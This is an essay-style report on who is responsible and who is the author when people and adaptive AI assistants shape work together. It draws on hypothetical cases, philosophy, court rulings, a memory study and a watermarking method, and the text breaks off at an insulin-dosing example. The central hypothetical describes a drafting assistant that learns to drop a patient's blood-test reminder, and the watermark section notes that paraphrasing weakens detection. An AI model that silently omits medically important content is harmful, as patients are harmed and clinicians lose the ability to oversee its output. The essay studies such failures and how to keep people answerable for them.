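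The assistant left out this reminder because the doctor had deleted others like it, but he never decided that this patient could do without a test. His own standard has probably changed too. At first he wanted to leave out what the reader already knew, but after a year of short drafts he may simply feel that a list of tests makes a letter look cluttered. Such a change is plausible given the experiments in which people picked up a biased network's way of judging faces, or adopted an assistant's ideas while feeling in full control of their writing.

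He could still have opened the record at any time. But an omission is harder to notice than a false statement, because nothing on the page looks wrong. The hospital and the developer also had some control and knowledge, at different times.

| When | Doctor | Hospital | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the assistant arrived | Controlled little, and knew only what his training covered | Chose the product and set the workload; could have asked what it learns from edits | Decided that it would learn from deletions; could have foreseen that it might learn to omit something important |
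| First months | Checked every draft; knew why he deleted each reminder, but not what the assistant was learning from it | Could have compared a sample of letters with the records | Could have tested whether drafts lose medical content as the assistant adapts |
| Later months | Checked less, and probably knew it | Could have seen in the logs that he was signing faster | Could have added a warning or a list of omitted items |
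| The day of the letter | Could have opened the record, but had nothing to prompt him | Could do almost nothing about this letter | Could do almost nothing about this letter |

Only the doctor could have prevented the harm on the last day, but by then he had little reason to suspect a problem. The hospital and the developer could have foreseen this kind of omission much earlier, but not this particular one.

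### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that machines that learn can cause harm for which nobody meets both conditions for responsibility. With ordinary machines, the operating manual passes control from the manufacturer to the user by stating what the machine will do. This manual may just be common knowledge. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle in the normal way is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is, because people don't expect candles to explode.

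No manual can specify how a machine will behave if it keeps learning after delivery. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this because the lift had changed its own settings since it was installed. A system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, so a mistake doesn't show that anyone built it badly. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face outcomes for which it cannot justly hold anyone responsible.

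The discharge letter partly fits this description. No manual could have listed the reminders that the assistant would leave out in its twelfth month, since that depended on what the doctor deleted. But the doctor signs every letter, whereas nobody approves each journey of a lift. In an example about diagnosing lung cancer, Matthias considers having an expert verify the machine's results, but rejects this because the machine is meant for places with no expert. A hospital has plenty of experts, though they may not have enough time to check the letters.

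The developer's excuse is also weaker than it appears. The developer could not have predicted this omission, but it could have predicted that an assistant learning from deletions would sometimes learn to delete the wrong thing. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the lift's manufacturer might still be responsible for selling it without properly advertising the dangers. He has since put more weight on corporate power. The Irish Times (2023) reports his view that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

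### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias identified only one of several problems. They distinguish four gaps, all of which could occur at the hospital:

- *Culpability.* Everyone may have a legitimate excuse. The doctor didn't know what the assistant had learned, the hospital had bought a product that seemed to work, and the developer never saw the letter.
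- *Moral accountability.* People often owe each other an explanation even when nobody is to blame. If the patient asks why the letter left out her test, the doctor can say only that the draft left it out and he didn't notice.
- *Public accountability.* Public bodies owe explanations to citizens. A public hospital may be unable to give one if the important choices were made by a private company that keeps its methods secret.
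- *Active responsibility.* This is the duty to prevent harm in the first place. People may not realise that they have it, or may lack the ability or motivation to carry it out. Nobody at the hospital thought it was their job to find out what the assistant was learning from its doctors.

The gap in active responsibility explains most of what went wrong, because it opened months before the harm, when there was still time to prevent it. Such a gap can also arise when people understand the technology. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that large bureaucracies produced gaps in culpability long before machines could learn, since many people can each contribute a little to an outcome that none of them controls. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands.

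Some philosophers think society can tolerate a gap in culpability. Simpson and Müller, whom Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, compare AI to bridges. Bridges occasionally collapse even though their builders took every reasonable precaution, and people accept that nobody is to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers have established standards of care for bridges, while those for AI are still in dispute. At the hospital, this argument would justify excusing everyone only if people had already agreed how often a doctor should check an adaptive assistant's drafts against the record.

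### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci want organisations to design systems so that people keep good enough control to be answerable for what the systems do, rather than look for someone to blame afterwards. They call this meaningful human control, a phrase from the debate on autonomous weapons, and use an account of it by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven that has two conditions.

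Under the *tracking* condition, the system must respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. *Meaningful human control* (2021) compares this to how the mercury in a thermometer follows a room's temperature. A system tracks a reason only if its behaviour would change if the reason changed. "System" here includes the people and the organisation as well as the software, so the assistant need not understand medicine if a doctor reliably corrects it.

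Under the *tracing* condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can and cannot do, recognise her own responsibility for it, and be able to act on that responsibility. The case of the discharge letters does not meet this condition. The developer's engineers knew that the assistant learned from deletions but not why this doctor deleted things, while the doctor knew his reasons but didn't know that the assistant would apply his deletions to patients with quite different needs. The hospital could have met the condition fairly easily by explaining to him how the assistant learns, or by asking someone to review its notes every month.

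Explaining the algorithm better would not be enough. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that an explanation may come only after the harm, and may reach only a few specialists. For example, even a perfect explanation of why the assistant left out the test would not have helped the doctor if it came a week later.

### When tracking becomes too easy

The discharge letters seem to do better on tracking. In the twelfth month the doctor wants short letters and gets them. If he began putting reminders back, the assistant would soon include them, so it also responds to changes in what he wants. But he wants short letters partly because he has read short drafts for a year, and those drafts no longer contain anything that would change his mind.

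If a thermometer also heated the room until the air matched its reading, the two would always agree, but the agreement would be no evidence that the thermometer was measuring anything. An assistant that shapes its user's preferences can satisfy the tracking condition in the same way.

Cao (2026), in *What Makes Creation Human?*, describes this process in creative work as a "preference-locking loop". A system predicts what someone will like from what she liked before and offers more of it. When she accepts it, that becomes data for the next prediction. The predictions become more accurate, while she has fewer occasions to form a new preference. Cao points out that a system may have data showing that someone liked blue in the past, but be unable to respond to her reason for using it now.

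Cao's remedy is a stricter condition called dynamic-reflexive tracking. The person's reasons must be able to change during the work, and she must be able to evaluate those changes, not just absorb them. Her new reasons must affect what happens next, and she must be able to reject the system's usual direction and set one it did not offer. The doctor met this standard in the first months, when he knew why he was deleting each reminder. He later failed it because he never considered whether he still had a good reason to leave such reminders out.

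This is an improvement, but Cao designed it for artists, whose own reasons matter most in their work. A doctor could think carefully about his letters, decide they should never mention blood tests, and make sure the assistant left them out. He would meet all of Cao's requirements and still endanger his patients.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) offers a better standard for this case. It follows the philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp in distinguishing motivating reasons, which actually move a person, from normative reasons, which count for or against an action whether or not they move that person. Meaningful human control requires a system to track normative reasons. Veluwenkamp worried that some normative reasons apply to everyone equally, so tracking them would not show whose reasons the system tracks or who is responsible. Baum and colleagues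 answer that many normative reasons belong to a role. The doctor has a reason to tell the family doctor about the test because he is the patient's doctor, however much he has come to dislike long letters. The assistant did not track that reason, so it fails the condition even though it matched his preferences perfectly.

Baum and colleagues also explain why nobody noticed the failure earlier. They describe an AI secretary that turns down meetings for the head of a research group. Each refusal has a good justification, such as a full diary, but over a week most of the refusals go to students, because students tend to ask at short notice. The head cares about supervising students and would object to the pattern, but couldn't see it from any single refusal. Similarly, each of the doctor's deletions was reasonable for the individual patient, and only someone who compared many letters could have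 seen that reminders were disappearing altogether.

Professional roles help because they come with standards that stay the same after a year of working with an assistant. The lighthouse writer has no such standards, so her best test may be Cao's questions about how her reasons changed.

### The doctor as crumple zone

After the accident, the hospital may correctly point out that the doctor signed the letter, but it could still be unfair to blame only the doctor. Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human role that absorbs the blame for a system that the person had little control over. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, blaming the human helps protect the technology and the organisation behind it.

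The best-known example involving AI is probably the Uber crash of March 2018, in which a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. *A Philosophical Account of Shared Autonomy and Moral Agency in Human–AI Teams* (Parks, 2025) summarises the official investigation. The software detected the pedestrian six seconds before the impact but reclassified her several times. By design, it also suppressed emergency braking and relied on the operator in the car to intervene. The operator was not paying enough attention, and prosecutors charged her over the death. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that Uber also bears some responsibility, because it chose to test unsafe features on public roads, and so do the Arizona authorities, who allowed the tests in order to attract technology companies.

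Neither the operator nor the doctor was simply a scapegoat, since each had a job to do and did not do it. How far the doctor is a crumple zone depends on whether he had a fair chance to do his part. Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, lists what a human in the loop needs, meaning a person whose step is required to complete a decision. That person must be able to understand what the AI proposes, be familiar enough with how it works, be able to weigh the moral and legal considerations, and have enough time for a proper review. If the hospital had given the doctor ten minutes for each letter, he would have little excuse. If it had doubled his patients because the assistant was saving him time, his signature would mostly be a formality.

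Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, object to the phrase "human in the loop" for this reason. It can reassure people without specifying what the human sees, when she can intervene or whether intervening makes any difference. They quote Ben Green's warning that policies of human oversight let government agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability for any harms that result". The hospital might not intend this, but once its policy requires a doctor to review every letter, its managers have less reason to find out whether anyone does.

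### Credit and blame

Suppose instead that the year had gone well, with clearer letters and fewer patients returning to hospital. The managers might praise the new assistant and hardly mention the doctor. Cao uses the term "credit–blame asymmetry", from Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2023), to describe how people who use AI may get less credit for good results but still take the blame for bad ones. The user is easy to blame because she usually decides to adopt or publish the AI's output, but others attribute part of any success to the system.

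The experiments that Cao cites support the first half of this claim better than the second. Formosa and colleagues (2025) found that people see someone less as the author of a work the more help she had, and that this doesn't depend entirely on whether the help came from a human or an AI. But people also held her less responsible, which would be surprising if all the blame stayed with her. Epstein and colleagues (2020) found that describing an AI as an agent shifted credit and responsibility from the artist to the technology's developer. These results suggest that AI can reduce a person's share of credit and responsibility. The experiments concern creative work, so they cannot show how people would judge a doctor whose patient was harmed.

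Some asymmetry between credit and blame would be fair. If the doctor signs a letter without reading it, he deserves little credit if it is good and may deserve blame for carelessness if it is bad. These judgements are consistent because both rest on how little he did. The asymmetry becomes unfair when the hospital credits the assistant with his careful work, and he then takes all the blame for a mistake he had no reasonable chance of catching.

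### Did someone choose the risk earlier?

One reply is that there is no responsibility gap, because people chose to rely on the system. A drunk driver may be unable to control her car at the moment of a crash, but she is still responsible because she chose to drink before driving. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci apply similar reasoning to AI. A military commander who knowingly deploys an unpredictable weapon can be culpable for the civilians it kills, and so can a manager who puts a car on the road knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour well enough. They write that such people "could and should have known better", but consider the argument more controversial for technology developers, who have less power over management decisions.

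The argument works well against the hospital, which chose the assistant on a particular day and could have asked before signing the contract how the product adapts and what would happen if doctors stopped checking. The company that makes the assistant made an equally definite choice to treat every deletion as a preference, even if the individual engineers had little say in it.

This argument works less well against the doctor, because he may never have made a comparable choice. He spent a few seconds less checking each letter as the drafts improved, and the improvement gave him a fairly good reason to do so. By the time he had stopped checking altogether, he had lost the habit that would have shown him the danger. The argument needs an earlier moment at which he had both control and knowledge, and there may not be one when a person and a system adapt to each other gradually. Still, he probably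 noticed at some point that he was signing letters he had not read properly. He was then responsible for taking that risk, even if he could not have guessed what form the harm would take.

Baum and colleagues propose "strict moral answerability", under which whoever delegates work to an AI system must answer for what the system does, even if she was not at fault, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. In the hospital case, nobody could use the lack of a clear culprit as a reason to say nothing, and the patient would be owed an explanation even if nobody deserved punishment. But the proposal doesn't settle who counts as the delegator, since the hospital delegated the drafting to the assistant and the doctor delegated his checking to it.

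### Can responsibility be shared?

Parks draws on the ethics of care, which starts from people's dependence on one another. When an action affects someone's life, a person or institution should be able to explain it, apologise and repair the harm. If nobody can, Parks considers that a further harm. To test whether AI supports care or replaces it, Parks suggests asking whether the caring relationship could continue without the AI, even if more slowly. The hospital would have passed this test easily in the first month. After a year, the doctor could still write a letter by himself, but he might well forget the blood test.

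This approach takes the patient's position more seriously than looking for a culprit does. She needs someone to tell her what happened and to make sure other patients get their tests. However, the person best placed to apologise is often not the one most at fault. The doctor knows her and will probably have to face her, so a duty to apologise could put him back in the crumple zone unless the hospital also admits its part.

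Buddeberg's account of shared responsibility covers a much wider group. It draws on the philosopher Karl-Otto Apel, who held that all people share a responsibility to discover common problems, discuss them and make sure that someone takes on the resulting tasks. It also draws on Iris Marion Young, who wrote about sweatshops and argued that everyone who takes part in an unjust system shares responsibility for changing it, to a degree that depends on their position and power. Buddeberg emphasises that shared responsibility adds to individual responsibility rather than replacing it.

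For the hospital, this means that doctors should talk to each other about how the assistant is changing their letters, and that managers and developers should listen. One such conversation might have revealed the missing reminders. Buddeberg also raises the broader question of whether AI-supported diagnosis will erode doctors' ability to make independent judgements, which no single doctor can settle. But shared responsibility gives little help in deciding who owes what to the patient. Young even included the victims of injustice among those responsible for ending it, because they have the strongest motive and often the best knowledge. That makes sense for exploited workers who can organise, but very little sense for this patient, who went home trusting that her doctors would tell each other about her new drug.

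### Following the chain

Carnevale and colleagues propose examining the whole chain of responsibility instead of asking whether the human or the machine holds control. Their method for assessing symbiotic systems includes identifying who is responsible for each part and consulting the people the system affects.

The chain in this case starts with the developer, who decided that the assistant would learn from deletions without recording the reasons for them. The hospital then bought the assistant and did not arrange for letters to be compared regularly with records. The doctor deleted reminders, checked less and finally signed a letter without comparing it with the record. The family doctor received the letter, which described a new drug but gave no plan for monitoring it, and did not query the omission. Nobody in this chain had the job of checking what the assistant had learned, a gap that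 the argument over control can hide.

But a chain doesn't show how much responsibility each person in it bears. The porter who wheeled the patient to the exit is in the chain too, and nobody would blame him. To explain why he is innocent and the hospital is not, we have to ask again what each controlled and could have known. Carnevale and colleagues offer a good way to find where to apply the two old conditions, but not a replacement for them.

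If we apply them at each step, the gap in this case is fairly small. The hospital seems to bear the most responsibility, because it controlled the workload and the checks and could have learned about the risk before it bought the product. The doctor bears some, since he knew he was signing letters without checking them. The developer's share depends largely on whether it warned the hospital that the assistant could learn to omit medical information. If the developer had given a clear warning, and the hospital had passed it on and left the doctor enough time, the doctor would bear most of the responsibility.

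These verdicts depend on details that an investigator may be unable to recover, such as which reminders the doctor deleted, when the assistant began to leave them out and how long he spent on each draft. If the hospital kept only the signed letters, nobody could tell whether the assistant had learned from him to leave out the test, or whether he would have left it out anyway.

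## Who is the author of co-created work, and can each share be proved?

Missing records also complicate authorship disputes. Suppose a publisher wants to buy the lighthouse story and asks the writer to confirm that she is its author. She supplied the premise, picked one of the assistant's openings, rewrote some scenes and kept others unchanged. Moral credit can come in degrees, but copyright gives an author the exclusive right to copy and distribute what she has written, so courts have to decide which parts have an author at all. If nobody is the author of the best scene, a rival publisher can probably reprint it without paying.

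Copyright and patent law mostly handle co-created work by keeping the line between user and tool that symbiotic AI blurs. Only a person can be an author or inventor, whatever the machine contributed. Applying this rule requires evidence of who did what.

### Why a machine cannot be an author

Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, built an AI system he called the Creativity Machine and tried to register the copyright in one of its pictures, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. His application named the machine as the sole author and himself as the owner. The US Copyright Office refused, and in March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal.

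In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, Judge Millett (2025) based the opinion on the wording of the Copyright Act. Copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and a machine has no life to measure. The Act also allows a surviving spouse, children or grandchildren to exercise some of the rights after an author dies, and it requires applicants to give the author's nationality or domicile. The law firm Finnegan adds that wherever the Act mentions machines, the context shows that they are tools. Earlier courts used similar reasoning to reject claims involving a wildflower garden, a monkey and the "creations of divine beings".

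This argument doesn't depend on how creative the machine was, because an AI system would have no surviving spouse even if philosophers agreed that it could be a full partner with intentions of its own.

As a fallback, Thaler asked the court to treat him like the machine's employer, since an employer counts as the author of what employees create in their jobs. According to JD Supra's *D.C. Circuit Holds that AI-Generated Artwork is Ineligible for Copyright Protection*, the court answered that the machine had no authorship to pass on to him. His other fallback was that he was the author himself because he had built and used the machine. The court never considered this argument, the one that matters to the lighthouse writer, because Thaler had given it up in his dealings with the Copyright Office.

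On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes that this leaves the decision standing without the Court having said whether it is right. It also leaves open how much a person who does claim to be the author has to contribute.

### How much does the person have to contribute?

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (January 2025) sets out the Office's position, following more than 10,000 public comments. The legal blog IP & Media Law Updates summarises the report in *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026). According to the report, someone who uses AI to assist her keeps her copyright, purely AI-generated material has none, and the Office has to judge everything in between case by case. Prompts alone are not enough for copyright, because they convey ideas, which copyright doesn't protect, and because the person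 who writes them can't predict the output. But a person can own a creative selection or arrangement of AI material, and her creative changes to it. She also keeps the copyright in anything she wrote herself that is still perceptible in the output.

The writer of the lighthouse story therefore owns the scenes she wrote and her revisions to the others. If she assembled the plot from twenty of the assistant's suggestions, she may own the arrangement too. She probably doesn't own the opening she picked from three options, apart from her changes to it, however good her choice was.

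A harder case is *Allen v. Perlmutter*, which a federal court in Colorado has yet to decide. In 2022 Jason Allen used the image generator Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a state art competition. He says he entered prompts at least 624 times, and each time Midjourney returned a grid of four images. He chose one, had the program produce variations on it, accepted one of those, retouched it in Photoshop and increased its resolution. He then applied to register the whole picture as his own.

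The U.S. Copyright Office offered to register Allen's changes if he disclaimed the image that Midjourney had generated. He refused, and the Office rejected his application. Its *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) defends that decision by comparing Allen to a collector who commissions a painting, gives the artist general directions and looks at several attempts before accepting one. Doing this doesn't make the collector the painter. American copyright doesn't reward effort as such, so the number of prompts doesn't help Allen's claim. The Office even counts it against him, arguing that someone who controlled the image would not have needed hundreds of attempts.

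Allen replies that the Office has a double standard, because photographers get copyright even when chance plays a part in their pictures. The Supreme Court ruled in the nineteenth century that a photographer can be an author, in a case about a portrait by Napoleon Sarony, who had posed his subject, chosen the costume and draperies, and arranged the light. The Office accepts that people can be authors when they use a machine, but argues that Allen made no decisions that specific. Most of what is visible in his picture came from the model's training and the random noise it starts each image with.

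The comparison with photography seems to help Allen less than he hopes. A photographer who waits all night for lightning leaves the strike to chance, but she decides where the camera points and when the shutter opens, and a viewer can see both decisions in the picture. Allen might be able to show similar decisions if his prompts described the composition in detail. But he declined to give them to the Office and described only the types of instruction they contained, such as the scene, the tone and the use of colour. The court therefore has to decide, without the prompts, how far they determined the picture.

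Both sides had finished their written arguments by early 2026, and the law firm McBrayer expected a ruling in the second or third quarter of the year. The Artificial Inventor Project's page on the case, *Allen v Perlmutter*, lists nothing after January. Even if Allen wins, the court might only tell the Office to reconsider his application, because he sued under a law against arbitrary agency action.

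### When the system takes corrections

In a footnote, the U.S. Copyright Office sets aside image models released since early 2025, which can revise a picture in response to plain English. Midjourney could not do this in 2022, so Allen could only take a whole image or try again. The record contains no evidence that his first 623 prompts influenced how the program handled the 624th.

A symbiotic assistant differs even more from the system in Allen's case. The writer can tell hers to change nothing in a scene except to make the keeper older, and it will apply what it has learned from a year of her corrections. That gives her much more control over the result. But a collector who asks a painter for ten rounds of changes still isn't the painter. Iteration alone doesn't show when an instruction has become specific enough to count as expression, and the courts will probably have to decide when it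 has.

A lawsuit filed in May 2026 raises a question closer to the writer's. Ankit Sahni photographed a sunset over a building, gave the photograph to an AI program and told it to apply the style of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. The Office refused to register the result. According to IP & Media Law Updates, Sahni's case may be stronger than Allen's, because his photograph is visible in the picture and it is unclear what he would have to disclaim.

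The writer's drafts are input to her assistant, roughly as Sahni's photograph was input to his program. She can claim a paragraph of her own that the assistant returns with a few words changed, because her expression is still in it. Her claim is much weaker if the assistant has only learned how she writes, because copyright doesn't cover style. So after a year of co-adaptation, the assistant could produce pages that sound exactly like her but have no author.

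### Inventors and their instruments

Patent law also requires a human inventor. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a US appeals court ruled against Thaler, who had named an AI system as an inventor. But while an author has to express something, an inventor has to conceive it, which means forming in the mind a "definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention".

In February 2024 the US Patent and Trademark Office told its examiners to decide whether a person who had used AI contributed significantly to the invention, using the test that courts use to identify joint inventors in a human team. The office withdrew this approach in November 2025, reasoning that the test compares people with one another and an AI system is not a person. It now treats AI as an instrument, like laboratory equipment or a research database, even when the AI generates ideas. Examiners apply the ordinary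 test of conception, and use the joint-inventor test only if several people were involved.

This makes some cases simpler. A chemist who designs a molecule and has an assistant simulate its behaviour is the inventor, and nobody has to weigh her share against the software's. But she might instead ask only for a molecule that will block a certain protein, and the assistant might propose a structure that works. Calling the assistant an instrument then doesn't settle when she conceived the invention, because an instrument such as a microscope doesn't propose anything. If she conceived it by reading the reply, almost anyone who typed the question could have been the inventor. If she never conceived it, the molecule has no inventor, and she cannot get a valid patent on it.

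Understanding the result afterwards isn't enough to establish authorship either, since a person may end up paraphrasing the system, as Levent Alpöge did for parts of the Riemann proof. A dispute would probably depend on what the chemist had in mind before the assistant replied. Her notebook might show that, and it is more reliable than her memory.

### Britain and China

Under Britain's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the author of a computer-generated work is the person who made the arrangements necessary for its creation, and the copyright lasts 50 years. This rule gives the work an owner, but it can be unclear who that is. For the lighthouse story, it could be the writer who typed the premise, the newspaper that paid for the assistant or the company that built it. The rule covers only works that have no human author, so it fits a story the assistant wrote alone better than one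 it wrote with the writer. In December 2024 the British government opened a consultation that included the option of abolishing the rule.

Chinese courts have been more willing to recognise users as authors. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court decided a case about a picture of a young woman that a man named Li had made with the image generator Stable Diffusion. Another person had used the picture online without permission. The court held that Li was the author because he had chosen the prompts and settings and adjusted them until the picture matched what he wanted. The US Copyright Office rejected much the same argument from Allen. Both systems treat the machine as a tool, but they differ on how much the user must do with it to count as the author.

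Even under a generous rule, a user still needs proof of authorship. In a later case, which it publicised in September 2025, the Beijing court rejected the claim of a user who could not produce original records of how he had made an image. The court did not accept a later recreation of the process as proof.

### What people remember after a week

Allen's lawyers and the Copyright Office at least agree on which image came from Midjourney, but the lighthouse writer may not know which ideas came from her assistant. To register her story in the United States, she has to disclaim any AI-generated material that is more than trivial. She may be filling in the form months after she wrote the story, and she then depends on source memory, which is memory of where an idea or text came from rather than of the idea or text itself.

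Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Memory Gap*, tested source memory in 184 adults in the United States and Britain. Each person worked on eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans. They gave five short ideas for each problem and later wrote a sentence about each idea. A chatbot supplied half of the ideas and half of the sentences, so everyone worked in all four combinations. About a week later, they saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 they had never seen. For each sentence they recognised, they had to say whether they had used AI to come up with the idea and whether they had used it to write the sentence. Fewer than a tenth had guessed that the study would test their memory.

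| Who had the idea | Who wrote the sentence | Source of idea correct | Source of sentence correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | Person | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Person | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

These figures are estimates from a statistical model, and the researchers also report them as changes in odds. The odds of correctly naming the idea's source were 95 per cent lower when the AI had the idea and the person wrote the sentence than when the person did both. They were 86 per cent lower when the person had the idea and the AI wrote the sentence.

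Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so a 95 per cent fall in odds means a smaller percentage fall in accuracy. Someone who is right 90 per cent of the time has odds of 0.9/0.1, or 9. A 95 per cent fall reduces those odds to 0.45, which is an accuracy of 0.45/1.45, or about 31 per cent. An 86 per cent fall reduces them to 1.26, which is an accuracy of about 56 per cent. The figures in the table are somewhat higher because the people in the study started from 92.4 per cent, not 90.

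Even so, 37.7 per cent is worse than tossing a coin. People recognised nearly all the sentences in this condition, so they must have claimed most of the chatbot's ideas as their own. They also often credited the chatbot with their own ideas when it had written them up.

This is probably because people judged the source of the idea by the wording of the sentence. The test showed them only the sentence, and 58 per cent mentioned using its style as a clue, such as its tone, grammar or American spelling. Those clues mislead people when the idea and the sentence come from different sources. A second analysis, which separates remembering from guessing, supports this explanation. People remembered the source of an estimated 39 per cent of the ideas they recognised, compared with 62 per cent of the sentences.

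They had little sense of how badly they were doing. Their confidence about an idea's source averaged 85 out of 100 when they had done all the work and 80 in both mixed conditions. In the mixed conditions, they were about as confident when wrong as when right.

The experiment was artificial in some ways. When people used the chatbot, they had to paste in its text and could only delete from it, so they never rewrote a sentence with it. They also had no particular reason to care about ideas for reducing ocean plastic, whereas a novelist may well remember how she came up with her best twist. But she would have to remember a year rather than a week, and her assistant has learned to write like her, which removes the clue people relied on most.

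If she disclaims too much, she gives away her own work, and if she disclaims too little, she registers material she didn't write, which could put the registration at risk. The U.S. Copyright Office cites a 2023 case in which a court invalidated a registration because the owner had knowingly failed to exclude someone else's material. Honestly forgetting who wrote a passage is different from knowingly claiming someone else's, but a writer who has read the results above might still hesitate before signing.

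### Keeping a log

The obvious remedy is to record each contribution as it is made. Zindulka and colleagues mention HaLLMark, a writing tool that keeps a history of the writer's prompts and the AI's contributions. Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection* reports that businesses that use AI to write much of their code have begun documenting what their engineers contribute, because they are unsure what copyright covers. They are also relying more on trade secret protection, which doesn't require a human author.

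A useful log would keep each version of a passage with a time and a source. For the first scene of the lighthouse story, it might contain the following entries:

| Time | Source | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 19:02 | Writer | Typed the premise and asked for three openings |
| 19:03 | Assistant | Returned the three openings |
| 19:07 | Writer | Kept the second, cut its last sentence and renamed the keeper |
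| 19:20 | Assistant | Suggested, unasked, that the keeper has a brother |
| 19:31 | Writer | Rejected the suggestion |
| 19:48 | Writer | Wrote a paragraph about the keeper's sister |

This answers most of the Copyright Office's questions. The assistant wrote the opening, apart from the writer's changes, and the writer wrote the paragraph. The log also shows that the idea of a sibling probably came from the assistant, though none of the suggestion's wording survives in the story. Writers with an opinionated assistant also took up its topics, sometimes to argue against it. The writer can ignore the log entry about the suggestion when she registers the story, because copyright doesn't protect the bare idea of a sibling. A chemist applying for a patent couldn't ignore a similar entry, because inventorship depends on who had the idea.

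Logs miss a suggestion that the writer read on her phone and retyped, or one she heard from a friend who had asked a chatbot. They also can't show how the assistant had influenced her taste before she typed the premise. Someone who stands to gain could edit a log, so a court might trust it more if the provider held a copy, or if the writer had deposited a digital fingerprint of the file when she made it. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the file, and the two no longer match if anyone changes a word. Depositing it proves that the log existed by that date without revealing its contents. That might suit someone like Allen, who doesn't want to hand over his prompts, though he would eventually have to reveal them if they were his evidence.

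### A watermark that records the role

Often nobody has kept a log, or only the finished text is available. Ordinary detectors try to tell whether AI wrote a text, which is of limited use when AI has helped with nearly every text. *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (Chang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes marking a text with the AI's role, which is assistive if the model edited something a person wrote and creative if it wrote a new text from a short description.

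Their method has three steps. The model first classifies the user's request as assistive or creative. It then generates its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, while the software makes the tokens on a list for that role more likely. Each role's list is a random half of the model's vocabulary. Normally the model gives every possible next token a score z and turns the scores into probabilities. The software adds a fixed amount δ to the score of each token on the list, which multiplies that token's weight relative to tokens not on the list by e<sup>δ</sup>.

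The smaller of the two models in the study uses δ = 1.5, which gives a factor of about 4.5. If the model would otherwise have picked from the list half the time, it does so about 82 per cent of the time. The preference is weaker in real text, because often few words are plausible as the next one.

Finally, anyone who has the two lists can count how many of a text's tokens appear on each. Suppose a text has 200 tokens, and 125 of them are on the creative list. A text with no preference should have about 100, because the list covers half the vocabulary. The chance of getting 125 or more by luck is the same as the chance of at least 125 heads in 200 tosses of a fair coin:

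p = Σ<sub>n=125…200</sub> C(200, n) × 0.5<sup>200</sup> ≈ 0.00025

Here C(200, n) is the number of ways to choose n tokens out of 200. The result is about 1 in 4,000. The two lists are drawn independently, so about half of the creative list is also on the assistive list, and the same text should have roughly 100 hits there, as expected by chance. The software reports the role with the smaller p, or reports that a human wrote the text if neither p is below a set threshold. In this example it would report the creative role.

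The figure of 1 in 4,000 applies to one text checked against one list. If a newspaper used it as a cut-off and checked 10,000 human-written articles against both lists, it would wrongly flag about five.

Chang and colleagues tested the method on film reviews, news stories, encyclopaedia entries and scientific abstracts. It sorted texts as human, edited by AI or created by AI, and was right 86 per cent of the time with GPT-2 and 90 per cent with a version of LLaMA-3, compared with a third for guessing. When it only had to separate edited texts from created ones, it scored 98 per cent with LLaMA-3, against 85 per cent for the best conventional detector. With GPT-2 it scored 80 per cent, against 78. When the researchers replaced every eligible word with a synonym, accuracy fell by less than 6 points for GPT-2 and less than 14 for LLaMA-3. It fell further when another model rewrote whole sentences.

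Both models are tiny by current standards, with 124 million and 3 billion parameters, and the bias made their text somewhat less natural by the researchers' statistical measure. The method also worked with up to six roles, but those were only numbered labels, so the test doesn't show whether a model could distinguish six real kinds of collaboration. Each text came from a single request, and nobody has tried the method on a conversation in which the assistant edits one paragraph, invents the next and then revises both, as happened with the lighthouse story. The method also works only on text from models whose providers build it in.

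A more basic limitation is that the watermark records how the model classified the request, which may not match what each side contributed. If the writer pastes in one weak sentence and asks the assistant to improve it, she may get back a page of new material marked as editing. If she describes every event of a scene in detail and asks for a draft, the draft will probably be marked as creative, even though the plot is hers. A copyright examiner would still have to look at the prompts.

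The watermark also fails in the case where people's memories were worst, when the AI supplies an idea and the writer puts it in her own words. None of the words come from the model, so there are no watermarked words to count. The writer will probably remember the text as entirely her own, and the only evidence of the AI's contribution would be a log made at the time.

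## Who is liable when a jointly shaped decision causes harm?

Courts also need evidence of what each side contributed to the harm. Suppose a man with diabetes uses an app that suggests how much insulin to inject before each meal and learns from his corrections. He likes large dinners, so for months he adds two units to the evening dose. The app starts suggesting higher doses, so he corrects it less and eventually accepts the number without reading it. One night he eats only a salad, takes the usual dose and collapses from low blood sugar. His corrections had led the app to suggest too much insulin, and he accepted the dose because the app had been right for months.

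### Fault and defect

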